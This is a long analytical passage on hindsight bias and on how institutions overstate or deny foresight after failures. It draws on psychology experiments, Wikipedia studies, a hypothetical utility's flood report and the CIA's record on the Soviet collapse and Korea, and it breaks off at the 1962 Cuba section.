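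People can misremember their earlier judgements even when they have not learned the outcome. In March 2014, days after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared with 239 people aboard, von der Beck and her colleagues asked 432 people to divide 100% among four possible explanations. A hundred of them took part again a year later, when searchers had still not found the aircraft and no new information had emerged about events on board. Fifty-eight of the hundred tried to reproduce their original answers. They had given a technical failure 21% on average, but they remembered giving it 41%. The other 42 gave their current opinions, and their average for a technical failure had risen from 20% to 50%.

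Von der Beck found no significant difference between the remembered answers of one group and the current opinions of the other, and concluded that people wrongly believed they had held their present view all along. The study had only 100 people, so it could easily have missed a partial memory of the original answers. A laboratory experiment with 94 people and an invented missing ferry produced the same pattern. The bias was not significantly larger when participants learned for certain why the ship had sunk than when they had only a likely explanation. If this holds in institutions, staff may begin to misremember their expectations as soon as investigators adopt a working theory, before anyone has established the cause.

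### Analysts, readers and overseers

Heuer applied this research to three groups who judge intelligence work: the analysts who write reports, the officials who read them, and the overseers who investigate after a failure. He pointed out that all three compare what they know now with what somebody knew or could have known earlier. He first published the argument in the CIA's internal journal in 1978.

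He applied the Nixon study to analysts, who will think their record is better than it is if they remember their estimates as the participants did. He applied the Gurkha study to overseers, since an investigator who knows the outcome is in the same position as somebody who has read the final sentence. The investigator will tend to think analysts should have foreseen an event even when the information available at the time did not make it foreseeable.

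The evidence on readers came from another series of experiments by Fischhoff. Some 320 people answered 75 factual questions from almanacs and encyclopedias and stated how confident they were in each answer. One group then saw 25 new questions of similar difficulty with the correct answers marked, and had to respond as if they had not seen the answers. On 19 of the 25 questions, and on 20 of 25 in a repeat of the experiment, this group gave the correct answers higher probabilities than people could reasonably have given without help. Because people underestimated how much they had just learned, Heuer inferred that officials who read a good intelligence report will often feel they learned little from it.

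Because of these biases, an analyst remembers having expected the event, while an overseer thinks the analyst should have expected it but failed to. Both overestimate how predictable it was. Each side may suspect the other of acting from self-interest, but Heuer stresses that the participants in these experiments showed the biases even though they had no stake in the answers.

The participants were also students, as he acknowledges, so he tried a small test on real analysts. He needed people who had given numerical probabilities for events whose outcomes were later beyond dispute, but the CIA rarely used such probabilities in its estimates. He found several, who had worked on two very different subjects, and asked them to recall their figures. He writes that conditions were "far from ideal", and the results were not clear-cut, though they tended to support the earlier experiments.

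Heuer nevertheless concludes that all three biases exist among intelligence staff, and expects them to be stronger in professionals whose careers depend on being right. His own test is too weak to support this. He has better support from similar psychological tests in which experts, including intelligence analysts, responded the same way as students. But his prediction of a stronger bias rests on an argument about careers and self-esteem, and the chapter gives no measurements to support it.

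### Wikipedia before and after the event

A biased author does not necessarily write a biased incident account. Editors may remove unsupported statements, and rules on sources may keep them out. Wikipedia is convenient for testing this because it stores every earlier version of each article and requires neutral wording and reliable sources.

Aileen Oeberst, Ina von der Beck and three colleagues, in a paper included in von der Beck's dissertation, collected German Wikipedia articles related to 33 events, including elections, official and personal decisions, sports results, scientific discoveries and disasters. For each event they took the last version before it happened, the first version that reported it and the version that stood eight weeks later, for a total of 99 texts. Ten raters who did not know the research question scored how strongly each text suggested that a particular event was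 likely to happen, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (highly).

Most kinds of article showed no significant change in these scores. The exception was articles about disasters, such as the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. These pointed to the disaster significantly more strongly eight weeks after it than before it. The first versions to report a disaster were no more suggestive of it than earlier versions, which fits the idea that the bias depends on explanations that writers need time to assemble. But the sample included only six disasters.

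The researchers also used a computer to count words they associated with hindsight, including words of cause, certainty and insight. Across all 33 events, the share of such words rose from 3.15% before the event to 3.49% eight weeks after it. The change is small, and the count is a crude measure because it included tentative words such as "maybe" as well as words of certainty.

Sentences such as "It was not surprising that this took place" were rare in every version and did not become more common afterwards. The articles changed mainly in what their editors chose to include. After the Fukushima disaster, editors added facts that people had known beforehand but the article had left out, such as the risks of that type of reactor. Even if each addition was accurate, well sourced and useful to readers, the article as a whole could still make the disaster look more predictable than it had looked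 before.

Raters who know about a disaster may themselves read too much into an article, which could have affected this study's results. In *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) report a further study that controlled for the raters' own bias. They found hindsight bias in individuals but not in Wikipedia articles, and their statistical analysis gave substantial support to the conclusion that the articles had none. This makes the earlier result for six disasters look less secure, but Meuer and Oeberst (2022) still maintain that the bias can appear in written work such as Wikipedia articles.

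### Writing about a dam, and reading about one

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that outcome knowledge can affect a text. Von der Beck and her colleagues gave 176 people the eleven invented newspaper articles about the Spanish dam and asked them to write a Wikipedia-style article in 35 to 40 minutes. Half the conditions included an extra clipping that reported the dam's collapse. Some participants wrote alone and others in groups of three, and all received instructions based on Wikipedia's rules.

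Three raters scored how strongly each article suggested a disaster at the dam, without knowing which condition it came from. Articles by people who knew of the collapse averaged 2.49 on the five-point scale, against 1.92 for the rest, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. This effect appeared even though participants had mostly followed the rules, using neutral wording and referring often to their sources. The computer's word count showed no difference between the two sets of articles.

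Authors who thought the collapse had been more likely and more inevitable also tended to write articles that scored higher. The researchers take this as evidence that the authors' bias carried over into their articles. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the analysis appears to combine people who knew of the collapse with people who did not, and the groups already differed on both measures. The scores were not significantly related to how foreseeable the authors thought the collapse had been.

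Writing in a group made no significant difference to the articles. Von der Beck cites two earlier studies that also found groups to be as biased as individuals, and a third that found them to be more biased. Colleagues who correct each other's random mistakes may not correct this bias, because they all know the outcome.

A biased text may also influence its readers. The same researchers tested 135 people who had not heard of a 2009 accident that killed 75 people at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Russia. Some read only background information, some also learned about the accident, and some read the post-accident Wikipedia article, which raters had judged to strongly suggest the accident. Readers of the article rated the accident as more inevitable than did people who had only learned of it, by 0.62 standard deviations. The two groups' ratings of likelihood and foreseeability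 did not differ significantly. The article also gave its readers more information about causes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a biased article from that of a longer one.

Further studies used the English article on the Fukushima plant. Among 446 people from six countries, those who read the version from after the disaster rated the disaster as more likely and more foreseeable, but no more inevitable, than those who read the version from before. This is nearly the reverse of the result for the Russian station. In a study of 144 people, the later version raised Americans' ratings of likelihood and foreseeability but had no significant effect on Vietnamese readers. Biased articles seem to influence some readers, but the results differ on which beliefs change and for whom.

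### From encyclopedia articles to incident accounts

None of these experiments involved an institution writing about its own failure. Wikipedia's volunteers seldom have their jobs at stake, and the people who wrote about the dam worked from made-up clippings and had less than an hour. People writing an official report may have months, access to the original files, and lawyers who question every sentence. They may also have strong motives to claim or deny foresight. Any of these differences could change the size of the effect, so the dam experiment is no guide to its size in a company's post-mortem.

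Institutions write incident accounts mostly about failures, and disasters were the only category in which raters' scores for the Wikipedia articles changed significantly. Institutions also tend to write in groups, which did not reduce hindsight bias in the dam experiment. It is therefore plausible that honest authors with accurate sources will make a failure look more predictable than it was by choosing the facts that explain it.

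The case for extending the results to explicit claims of foresight is much weaker. The Wikipedia editors almost never wrote that an event had been obvious, and they had no predictions of their own to defend. The Nixon study is better evidence that people might sincerely write "we predicted it" when they had not, but it tested individuals answering from memory rather than institutions with written records.

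The Wikipedia studies do suggest that readers of incident accounts could compare descriptions written before and after the event. Suppose the water company's July description of Mill Lane mentioned only the station's age and capacity, while the description in its October report begins with the low river wall and the blocked culvert. Both could be accurate, and the company may well have known about the wall and the culvert in July. But the October description shows which facts seemed important after the flood, and a reader who sees only that version could easily assume they had seemed just as important before it.

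## Why institutions claim foresight, and why they sometimes deny it

Most participants in the experiments on hindsight gained nothing by appearing to have known the outcome. But the people who write the water company's report on Mill Lane may have budgets, jobs and legal liability that depend on what they say the company knew before the flood, and these interests do not all favour the same answer.

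### Who gains from which claim

People whose job is to warn of risks benefit from showing that they gave a warning. If a company's risk engineers can show that they saw a flood coming, they have a strong argument for more staff next year, and managers will be slower to ignore their next memo. If they gave no warning, somebody will ask what the company pays them for. They therefore have a reason to draw attention to the warnings that came true, and to write many of them, since they lose little when a warning comes to nothing but failing to give one could end their careers.

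The managers who put off building a flood wall have the opposite interest. If nobody could have known about the flood, they made a reasonable decision and were unlucky. If the engineers warned them in March, they have to explain why they did nothing. They may have a good explanation, such as having spent the money on a station at greater risk, but "nobody could have known" is shorter and raises fewer questions. A manager who paid for precautions before the flood doesn't have this reason to deny foresight and will probably want the credit.

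Regulators, legislators and investigators usually gain from finding that the failure was avoidable. An inquiry that blames bad luck has little to recommend and does nothing to justify the overseers' powers. Even overseers with no such interest can reach the same conclusion through hindsight. Roese and Vohs describe a manager who hires someone with solid credentials and dismisses him a year later. Her superiors then find "warning signs" they think she should have noticed, and give her a poor evaluation because of that one decision. Henriksen and Kaplan, in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, warn that people who investigate medical errors with the outcome in mind may fail to understand why the staff's actions made sense at the time. An overseer may also have its own decisions to defend. If the regulator inspected Mill Lane in June and approved it, its officials would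 benefit as much as the managers if the flood were judged unforeseeable.

After a utility's riverside station floods, the utility looks incompetent to its regulator if it had no idea this might happen, and worse if it knew and did nothing. It may therefore be tempted to say that it understood the general risk but could not have foreseen this particular flood. That may be true, but it also lets the company claim vigilance and deny fault at once, so a reader should check the two claims separately.

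These interests show only who would benefit from a claim. An engineer who gains from having warned may really have warned.

### Prior knowledge in court

In a lawsuit, a claim of foresight can amount to an admission. Negligence generally depends on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the harm and guarded against it. If the company boasts in a press release that it had identified the flood risk, claimants can use the statement as evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Investors may sue too. If the company told them in April that its stations were well protected, evidence that its managers believed otherwise would help to show an intent to mislead rather than an honest mistake.

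The company's lawyers therefore have reason to replace "we had warned" with "unforeseeable", or to leave out any mention of foresight. But they cannot safely plead complete ignorance, because a claimant can reply that a competent utility would have known. If the dispute is over whether the company assessed its risks at all, they may need the March memo to show that it did.

Lawyers also have to consider how judges and juries will see the evidence in hindsight. Roese and Vohs cite several studies in which hindsight affected how people judged a defendant's conduct. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes one from 1999 in which people reviewed information about a hazardous stretch of railway. Those who had learned of a severe accident there said they had foreseen it to a greater extent than people who knew of no accident.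 Evidence of prior knowledge can also affect judgments of causation. On the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's website, Elizabeth Gilbert reports studies in which people saw someone as more of a cause of a bad outcome if that person should have known things might go wrong, even when the person had acted no differently from someone with no reason to know. Under the law, people are generally supposed to consider causation and knowledge separately.

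*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) begins with a criminal case. On March 31, 2009, six scientists and a former government official met in L'Aquila, Italy, to discuss recent tremors and concluded that nobody could predict a major earthquake. Six days later, an earthquake killed 300 people. In 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison for manslaughter. Bernstein and colleagues think the court probably overestimated what the group could have known. The case is a less clear example of hindsight than they suggest, because prosecutors accused the group of falsely reassuring residents, and a court can assess that charge without assuming the earthquake was predictable. An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in 2014.

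American judges use the phrase "fraud by hindsight" for a related mistake in lawsuits by investors. Judge Henry Friendly used it in *Denny v. Barber* (1978), a shareholder's case concerning a bank. He objected that the plaintiff had mostly taken disclosures from later annual reports and alleged that the bank should have made them in earlier ones. On this reasoning, a loss and a later admission of the problem do not show that executives knew about it earlier, so investors need evidence of what the executives knew when they made the disputed statements. The doctrine protects companies from judgements based only on the outcome, but a judge who applies it too readily could dismiss a sound case, since investors can sue only after a loss. It also makes careless claims of foresight riskier, because a chief executive who announces "we saw this coming" supplies some of the evidence that investors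 would otherwise lack.

### Hindsight among those responsible

If people's interests affect how they look back, those responsible for a bad outcome should see it as less foreseeable than bystanders do. Therese Louie tested this in 1999 with business students who decided whether to buy a stock. Some judged its prospects without knowing the outcome, while others first learned that the price had risen or fallen. *Tackling the Monday-Morning Quarterback* (Louie, Rajan and Sibley, 2007), a later review, reports that decision makers showed hindsight bias when the result was good but not when it was bad.

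Observers usually show hindsight bias whether a result is good or bad. Louie and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which three groups read about a manager's decision. One group predicted the result, while the other two learned that the decision had succeeded or failed and then stated what they would have predicted. Both results seemed more obvious to the people who knew them. *I Knew We Would Win* (Louie, Curren and Harich, 2000) examines competing teams, whose situation is closer to an institution's. The researchers expected team members to show the bias only when it suited them, and the 2007 review counts the study among those that replicated the difference in bias between good and bad results.

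The stock market game that Mark and colleagues ran, in which players found their own extreme losses less foreseeable than others did, fits this pattern. Two of the researchers had earlier studied real layoffs at a manufacturing company. Workers who lost their jobs rated the layoffs least foreseeable, colleagues who kept theirs rated them more foreseeable, and other members of the community rated them most foreseeable. But the workers had not decided on the layoffs, so this result is about people harmed by an event rather than people who caused it. Groß and Bayen cite a more direct test from 2010, in which participants imagined losing money on a risky stock they had bought. They rated the loss as less foreseeable after it happened than before, which is the reverse of hindsight bias.

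Markman and Tetlock (2000), in *'I couldn't have known'*, examined the effect of having to answer for a decision. They asked 163 students to imagine investing $10,000 in one of three car companies. Some students expected an interview about how they had decided, while the others knew their answers would stay confidential. Some had also read forecasts of good and bad events that might affect each company. All the students then learned that they had gained or lost $2,000 and that something bad had happened to their chosen company, an event the forecasts had included. Two judges counted excuses such as "I couldn't have known" in the students' written reactions.

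| Average number of excuses | Had read the forecasts | Had not read them |
|---|---|---|
| Expected an interview | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Answers confidential | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The students who made the most excuses really had not seen the forecasts. Those who expected an interview and had read the forecasts made the fewest, although the experiment does not establish that they differed from the confidential group who had also read them. Markman and Tetlock thus found that people who expect questions make more use of a true excuse, which is different from inventing a false one. The water company's managers might find it easier to say "we couldn't have known" if nobody had sent them a memo. Excuses did not differ significantly between students who gained money and those who lost it, perhaps because students who gained $2,000 also learned that another company would have earned them $4,000.

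Other experiments seem to contradict these results. Bernstein and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which people who imagined arriving too late for a discount on a desirable watch showed more hindsight bias than people who imagined arriving in time. This is apparently because it is less painful to miss something one was never likely to get. In a later study, people who imagined missing a flight by ten minutes showed more bias than those who imagined missing it by fifty, if a lot of money was at stake.

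Blank and Peters (2010), in *Controllability and hindsight components*, tried to explain the contradiction with an experiment on 210 people. They varied how much control people had over a bad outcome, and measured foreseeability separately from inevitability. Their results strongly supported the view that people judge bad outcomes less foreseeable in hindsight, and that any increase in hindsight bias is confined to inevitability. Perceived control also had some influence. If a manager at Mill Lane said that the station was bound to flood but that he could not have known this, he would therefore show more hindsight bias when asked whether the flood was inevitable than when asked whether it was foreseeable.

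*Making sense of failure* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2007) proposes a model in which hindsight bias depends on what explanation people can find. If a manager can blame a flood on something outside his control, such as a neighbour's blocked culvert, he will tend to think it was likely all along. If he finds no satisfying explanation, he will put it down to chance and show little or no bias. If his own mistake is too obvious to ignore, he may accept responsibility and conclude that he should have seen the flood coming, but keep this to himself. This last possibility is a problem for anyone studying incident accounts, because a manager who publicly denies that the flood was foreseeable may privately believe the opposite.

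Overall, the experiments support the idea that people see their own failures as less foreseeable than others do, but there are exceptions. Pezzo and Beckstead found a larger hindsight bias for events that students considered more controllable, although the wish to avoid blame should have made it smaller, at least for bad events. Groß and Bayen call the evidence that hindsight bias serves such psychological purposes "mixed and inconclusive" and note that most of it comes from imaginary scenarios.

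### One note in successive drafts

An account can also drift without any single person having a distorted memory. Suppose that in April a maintenance planner at the water company sent the head of operations a note that read, "I'd put the chance of losing one of our twelve riverside stations to flooding this summer at about 10%." He wrote 30 other risk notes that year, on subjects from burst mains to power cuts, and none of those events happened. After the August flood, the head of operations finds the note and drafts a sentence for the incident report:

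"In April, one of our planners estimated about a 10% chance that we would lose a riverside station to flooding this summer. The estimate was in one of 31 risk notes he wrote this year."

A personnel manager worries that reporters will track down the planner. She suggests writing "we", as companies normally do when describing their employees' work. The sentence now begins "In April we put the chance at about 10%", although only the planner had considered the question and the head of operations would have said 2%.

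The chief engineer objects to the 10% because the planner had guessed it, and printing it would make it look like the result of a proper study. He changes the sentence to "In April, in one of 31 risk notes, we warned that flooding could put a riverside station out of action this summer."

A communications officer then asks which station this means. People in the town know Mill Lane but have never heard of "riverside stations" as a category, and Mill Lane is undoubtedly one of the twelve. She writes, "In April, in one of 31 risk notes, we warned of flooding at Mill Lane." The last editor, who has to shorten the report by a third, sees no reason for a report on a flood to mention notes about burst mains. The published sentence is:

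"In April we warned of flooding at Mill Lane."

If the twelve stations were equally at risk and would flood independently, a 10% chance of losing at least one meant a chance of a little under 1% for Mill Lane. The company has turned this into an unqualified warning. Each editor had a defensible reason for the change, and none meant to exaggerate. They went wrong because they each checked the new sentence against the previous draft instead of the note.

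The same note could have led just as innocently to a denial. A company lawyer might correctly observe that the planner did not mention Mill Lane, had no authority to speak for the company, and thought it unlikely that any of the twelve stations would flood. On that basis, she could write, "The company had no warning that Mill Lane would flood," and readers would never learn that the planner had raised the subject of flooding.

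This example shows only that honest editing can produce drift. In a real case, the drafts might show that someone objected to an edit and a senior manager insisted on it.

### Incentives or ordinary cognition

One explanation for drift is that people slant their accounts to suit their interests. Another is that ordinary cognition is enough to cause it, since Fischhoff's participants showed hindsight bias even though they had no stake in the results. Knowing the outcome could also explain the edits to the planner's note, because after the flood Mill Lane is the station people care about and the notes on burst mains seem irrelevant.

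In *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined the results of earlier studies and concluded that the main cause of the bias may be cognitive rather than motivational. The bias was small overall, with a correlation of 0.17, or about 3% of the variation in people's judgements. They estimated that at most 7% to 27% of people might make a different decision because of it, depending on the task and the outcome information, and that in some conditions nobody would. These figures are averages from experiments and cannot rule out a large effect in a particular institution. But anyone who attributes a very large drift to hindsight alone should explain why the bias was so much stronger than usual.

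Surprise can lead people to deny foresight even when they have no motive to do so. Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, defence, or making sense*, argues that hindsight bias can reverse when people fail to make sense of an unexpected outcome. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched animations of traffic, some ending in a crash, and estimated when somebody who did not know the ending would realise that a crash was coming. They placed this moment too early for moderately surprising crashes, which is the usual bias, but too late for very surprising ones, even though nobody could blame them for the crashes.

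This weakens the evidence from the stock market games. People who choose a stock presumably expect it to do well, so a loss is likely to surprise them more than an observer. They might rate it as less foreseeable for that reason alone. Markman and Tetlock's experiment is harder to explain through surprise. The students who had seen no forecasts all had the same information, yet those who expected an interview made more excuses. But the researchers counted what students wrote, which may differ from what the students believed.

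A better experiment would give everyone the same file, record their estimates, and then choose at random who would be held responsible for the result. Any difference between the two groups in the estimates they later reported could not come from how much they had expected the event. The experiment could also pay some participants for accurate recall. If payment made their answers accurate, they had probably remembered their estimates all along, while any remaining errors would more likely come from memory.

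Comparing an institution's statements to different audiences can help separate the effects of hindsight from those of self-interest, even though researchers cannot assign blame at random in a real institution. Suppose the water company's finance director tells investors on Monday that the company had identified the flood risk at Mill Lane, then testifies on Tuesday that it had no reason to expect a flood there. Hindsight cannot explain the change, since he knew about the flood on both days. His interests could explain it, but so could different legal definitions or a memo he read on Monday night. If the company dropped its denial after settling the lawsuit, that would also suggest that liability had influenced the denial, unless new documents had emerged in the meantime.

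Investigators can also compare what people in different roles remember with what each of them wrote before the event. Comparing memories alone is not enough, because risk engineers probably received more warnings than managers and so would remember more. If both groups exaggerate their earlier estimates by similar amounts, ordinary cognition is the simpler explanation. If the engineers exaggerate theirs while the managers understate theirs, incentives become a more plausible explanation, though investigators would still need to rule out differences in how surprised the two groups were.

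Incentives can shape an account even if they don't affect anyone's memory. Ten employees may sincerely remember ten different versions of what the company expected in March, and a manager has to choose one for the report. If he chooses an inaccurate version because it suits the company, the error came from ordinary memory, but incentives determined which error was published. An investigator would have to interview the other employees to discover this, since the one he quoted sincerely remembers it that way.

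## Intelligence agencies' accounts of what they predicted

After a surprise, intelligence officials and the politicians they serve often disagree about whether the agencies warned of it. Outsiders usually cannot settle the argument because the forecasts are secret. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is an exception because within eight years the CIA had released enough of its forecasts for readers to check the claims of both its defenders and its critics.

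### Four predictions about the Soviet Union

The critics' favourite evidence was a 1991 article by Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA from 1977 to 1981. He wrote that the agency's official view of the Soviet crisis had "missed by a mile". In *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, Berkowitz (2008) found that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan cited the article repeatedly between 1991 and 2003, including in a speech introducing a bill to abolish the CIA. Berkowitz found no instance of Moynihan quoting an intelligence report in those years.

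In a speech in May 1992, Robert Gates, then the CIA's director, claimed that the agency had warned policymakers well in advance of the economic and political crises that led to the Soviet collapse, according to *CIA Defended on Assessing Soviets* in the Los Angeles Times. Berkowitz and Richelson went further in *The CIA Vindicated: The Soviet Collapse Was Predicted*, published in The National Interest in 1995. They argued that the intelligence agencies had warned of the weakening economy, then of the fall of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the breakup of the country.

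A year later, in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, MacEachin tried to show only that the CIA had not been blatantly wrong, which was easier than proving it right. He was also defending his own work, since he had run the agency's Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 until March 1989.

These writers were often arguing about different things. "The CIA predicted the Soviet collapse" could mean that it foresaw the economic decline, the political crisis, the attempted coup of August 1991 or the breakup into separate states, and the agency's record differs for each.

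### Economic decline

Turner's own testimony is the best evidence against the charge that the CIA missed the Soviet economic decline. As director, he testified every year to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. He told its members in 1977 that Soviet growth was slowing, and in 1979 that further decline was inevitable through most of the 1980s. In 1980 he added that the economy might look so dismal by the middle of the decade that the leadership would turn to structural reform. Gorbachev attempted structural reform after taking power in 1985.

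Yet in 1991 Turner wrote that he had never heard the CIA suggest that numerous Soviets recognised a growing, systemic economic problem. MacEachin points out that the CIA said at all four of Turner's hearings that the Soviet leadership knew of its economic problems. Turner may have been thinking of academics and political thinkers outside the leadership who believed the system was broken. Even so, his article is a rare case of a former director claiming less foresight than his own testimony shows.

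The critics have a stronger case about the CIA's economic figures. The agency estimated that the Soviet economy was growing by nearly 2% a year in the early 1980s, while Berkowitz writes that growth was close to zero. The CIA's *World Factbook* for 1987 put East Germany's output per person $100 above West Germany's. MacEachin blames two analysts who converted the figures into dollars by different methods, and notes that another CIA handbook that year put West Germany 32% ahead. Gates conceded in his speech that the agency had considerably understated the burden of Soviet military spending.

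In November 1991 a panel of outside economists, reporting to the House intelligence committee, criticised the way the CIA compared the Soviet and American economies. But the panel found it hard to believe that anyone could have read the agency's annual reports since 1975 and concluded that the Soviet economy was booming. The CIA was therefore right that the economy was in trouble, but it often overestimated the economy's size and underestimated the burden of military spending.

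### Political crisis

Before 1989 the agencies did worse on politics. In a November 1985 National Intelligence Estimate on the strains in Soviet society, they concluded that for the next five years "and for the foreseeable future" these troubles would not challenge the Kremlin's system of political control. Berkowitz quotes this passage but finds it noteworthy that the collapse came just after the five years ended. The timing does not make the forecast correct, because the forecast extended beyond five years. Besides, when the five years ended in November 1990, the agencies were writing that the old communist order was "in its death throes".

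MacEachin was franker about this weakness at the time than he was later. In December 1988 Gorbachev surprised Washington by announcing that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000. *At Cold War's End* (Fischer, 1999), a CIA collection of declassified forecasts, quotes MacEachin admitting to Congress soon afterwards that the CIA had "never really looked at" the Soviet Union as a country in which pressure for political transformation might be building. He added that he would not have published such a study if one had existed, because people would have called for his head.

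In his 1996 monograph, MacEachin wrote that economic and social conditions had made it inevitable that "something would happen", and that the CIA had clearly reported this. The two statements are compatible only because "something" is so vague. In papers from the early 1980s, CIA analysts described ethnic divisions, corruption and widespread cynicism, and they expected a political confrontation sooner or later. But anyone who read only the monograph would think the agency had studied the prospects for political change more closely than its chief Soviet analyst believed in 1988 that it had.

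From 1989 the CIA's record is much better. The CIA's *Rising Political Instability Under Gorbachev*, finished in April 1989, described the Soviet Union as less stable than at any time since Stalin's purges of the 1930s. The other agencies were less worried, and the joint estimate they issued with the CIA that November called the turmoil manageable. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence, John Helgerson, dissented, seeing a significant chance that Gorbachev would progressively lose control. The CIA, rather than the intelligence community as a whole, can fairly take credit for that dissent.

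Berkowitz blurs this distinction. He attributes to "the 1989 NIE" a warning that frightened members of the Soviet elite might attempt a coup, but his footnote cites the CIA's April paper. His readers would conclude that all the agencies had agreed on a gloomier view than the one they published in November.

Gates's account of the political crisis is mostly accurate. He claimed that the CIA had warned repeatedly of a deepening crisis from 1989 on, and admitted that until early that year it had not considered that Gorbachev might unintentionally bring down the state. One of his examples is weaker evidence than he suggested. In May 1989 analysts gave Gorbachev a 50-50 chance of staying in power for another three to four years, and he lasted about two and a half, but the forecast would have fitted equally well if he had stayed.

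### The coup attempt of August 1991

In November 1990 the agencies jointly estimated the chance of military intervention in Soviet politics over the next year at one in five or less. According to the text in Fischer's *At Cold War's End*, they considered a coup the least likely form of intervention.

By the spring of 1991, officials were taking the possibility more seriously. On April 10, the National Security Council memo *The Gorbachev Succession* (Gompert and Hewett, 1991) asked the CIA for a closely held analysis of what might bring about a change of leader. On April 25, the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis sent the council a separate memo, *The Soviet Cauldron*, which said that leaders of the army, the interior ministry and the KGB were preparing for a broad use of force. It noted that some 50,000 troops had deployed smoothly into Moscow on March 28. *The Soviet Cauldron* predicted that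 plotters would set up a committee of national salvation that would promise temporary measures, but doubted that it would succeed.

On August 19 a group of hardliners announced that an emergency committee had taken power. Their coup collapsed within three days. Berkowitz and Richelson are right to call the CIA's analysis prescient, but they list what "The Soviet Cauldron" got right without mentioning how many other possibilities it raised. These included riots, massive strikes, the rise of a powerful new leader, and the death of Gorbachev or of Boris Yeltsin, soon to be president of Russia. The paper gave no date or probability for a coup. It also predicted that plotters would begin by arresting or killing Yeltsin, but he remained free and led the resistance.

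The CIA's last warning came on August 17, when Gates, then deputy national security adviser, handed President George H. W. Bush the agency's daily brief. Berkowitz compares the two men's memoirs. Gates remembered a warning of a strong chance that the conservatives would act within the next few days, while Bush remembered a report that they might feel compelled to act, with no specific information about what they would do or when. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told Berkowitz and Richelson that he had received no warning that a coup was about to occur.

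The sentence Gates quotes from the brief describes a growing danger that hardliners would "precipitate large-scale violence", which fits Bush's recollection at least as well as Gates's. The CIA did warn the White House that a coup was possible and described quite accurately what one might look like, so Scowcroft's denial is too broad if it means nobody raised the subject. But the agency did not predict this coup. Gates had acknowledged in 1992 that it did not forecast the timing, and added that even the plotters had decided at the last minute.

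### The breakup

The claim that the agencies predicted the breakup rests mainly on two documents from 1991. In "The Soviet Cauldron", CIA analysts wrote that by the end of the decade, if not earlier, some republics would probably be independent and the rest, including Russia, would form a confederation. In June the agencies jointly concluded that the USSR "in its present form will not exist five years from now". This was a real prediction, because it would have been wrong if the Soviet Union had survived unchanged until 1996.

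The estimate also came only six months before the Soviet Union ended. It described the most likely outcomes as a smaller union, after six republics had left fairly peacefully, or a violent fragmentation, with famine and with warfare within and between republics. Instead, the whole union dissolved in December without the general chaos that the estimate had associated with a complete breakup. Fischer acknowledges that even in September, after the coup had failed, the agencies did not envision 15 new countries.

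MacEachin concedes that the CIA did not forecast the breakup "either in timing or form", at least not with the sense of inevitability that he finds in its critics' accounts. He argues that this inevitability is largely hindsight, and asks whether the Soviet Union would still have broken up in 1991 if Gorbachev's predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, had lived longer and the party had replaced him with the Moscow party boss, Viktor Grishin. The question is a good challenge to the critics, but it also raises a problem for the CIA's defenders, because if the breakup depended on such accidents, Turner's warnings about growth in the 1970s were not predictions of it.

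Berkowitz and Richelson's subtitle therefore overstates the agencies' record, although they did better than Moynihan allowed. Arnold Horelich, a RAND expert and former CIA analyst, gave a more balanced verdict in 1992, telling the Los Angeles Times that the CIA had been good at detecting the Soviet economy's decline but no better or worse than anyone else at anticipating how far and how fast the system would fall apart.

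The written forecasts may understate what some officials suspected. In July 1990 the American embassy in Moscow sent Washington a cable about the possible collapse of the Soviet Union. A diplomat recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) that the embassy was anxious to avoid a formal finding that a breakup was possible or likely, because a leak might have set off a successful coup. MacEachin's remark about people calling for his head suggests a similar caution within the CIA. A missing forecast therefore does not prove that nobody had the idea, though an institution should not get credit for predictions that its staff were afraid to write down.

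The CIA also selected most of the documents in this dispute. Fischer, a member of its History Staff, concluded that the estimates "stand up well", but his collection covers only 1989 to 1991 and so leaves out the mistaken estimate of 1985. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* cautions in an introductory passage that the agency's declassified studies are unevenly available. Selection matters less for the economic forecasts, since Turner testified in public and critics could always have looked for testimony that contradicted him. It matters more for the political forecasts, because readers need to see the false alarms to judge the record. Fischer mentions some of these, including a November 1991 warning of the worst civil disorder since the Bolsheviks consolidated power.

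### South Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. The next day the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, testified to the Senate Appropriations Committee and told reporters that the agency had known of conditions in Korea that could have meant an invasion that week or the next. His statements made it sound as though the CIA had expected an attack within two weeks.

The CIA had reported that North Korea was dangerous, and this part of its defence is sound. In *Current Capabilities of the Northern Korean Regime*, an estimate dated June 19, its analysts judged that the North's forces could achieve limited objectives in a short campaign, including the capture of Seoul. North Korean troops took the city on June 28.

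But the CIA's analysts had warned only that North Korea was capable of invading, and had not predicted that it would. They had used information available up to May 15, so the date on the cover makes their work look closer to the invasion than it was. In January the agency had called an invasion unlikely unless the North gained clear superiority over the South Korean army. Hillenkoetter's statement was literally true because it said "could have", but it would have been equally true of many other weeks that spring.

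### The missing photographs of Cuba, 1962

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet medium-range missiles in western Cuba. No U-2 had flown directly over that part of the island for more than five weeks, although the first of these missiles had arrived in mid-September. When members of Congress asked about the delay, Kennedy administration officials attributed it to bad weather, which would mean nobody in Washington was to blame if it was the whole explanation.

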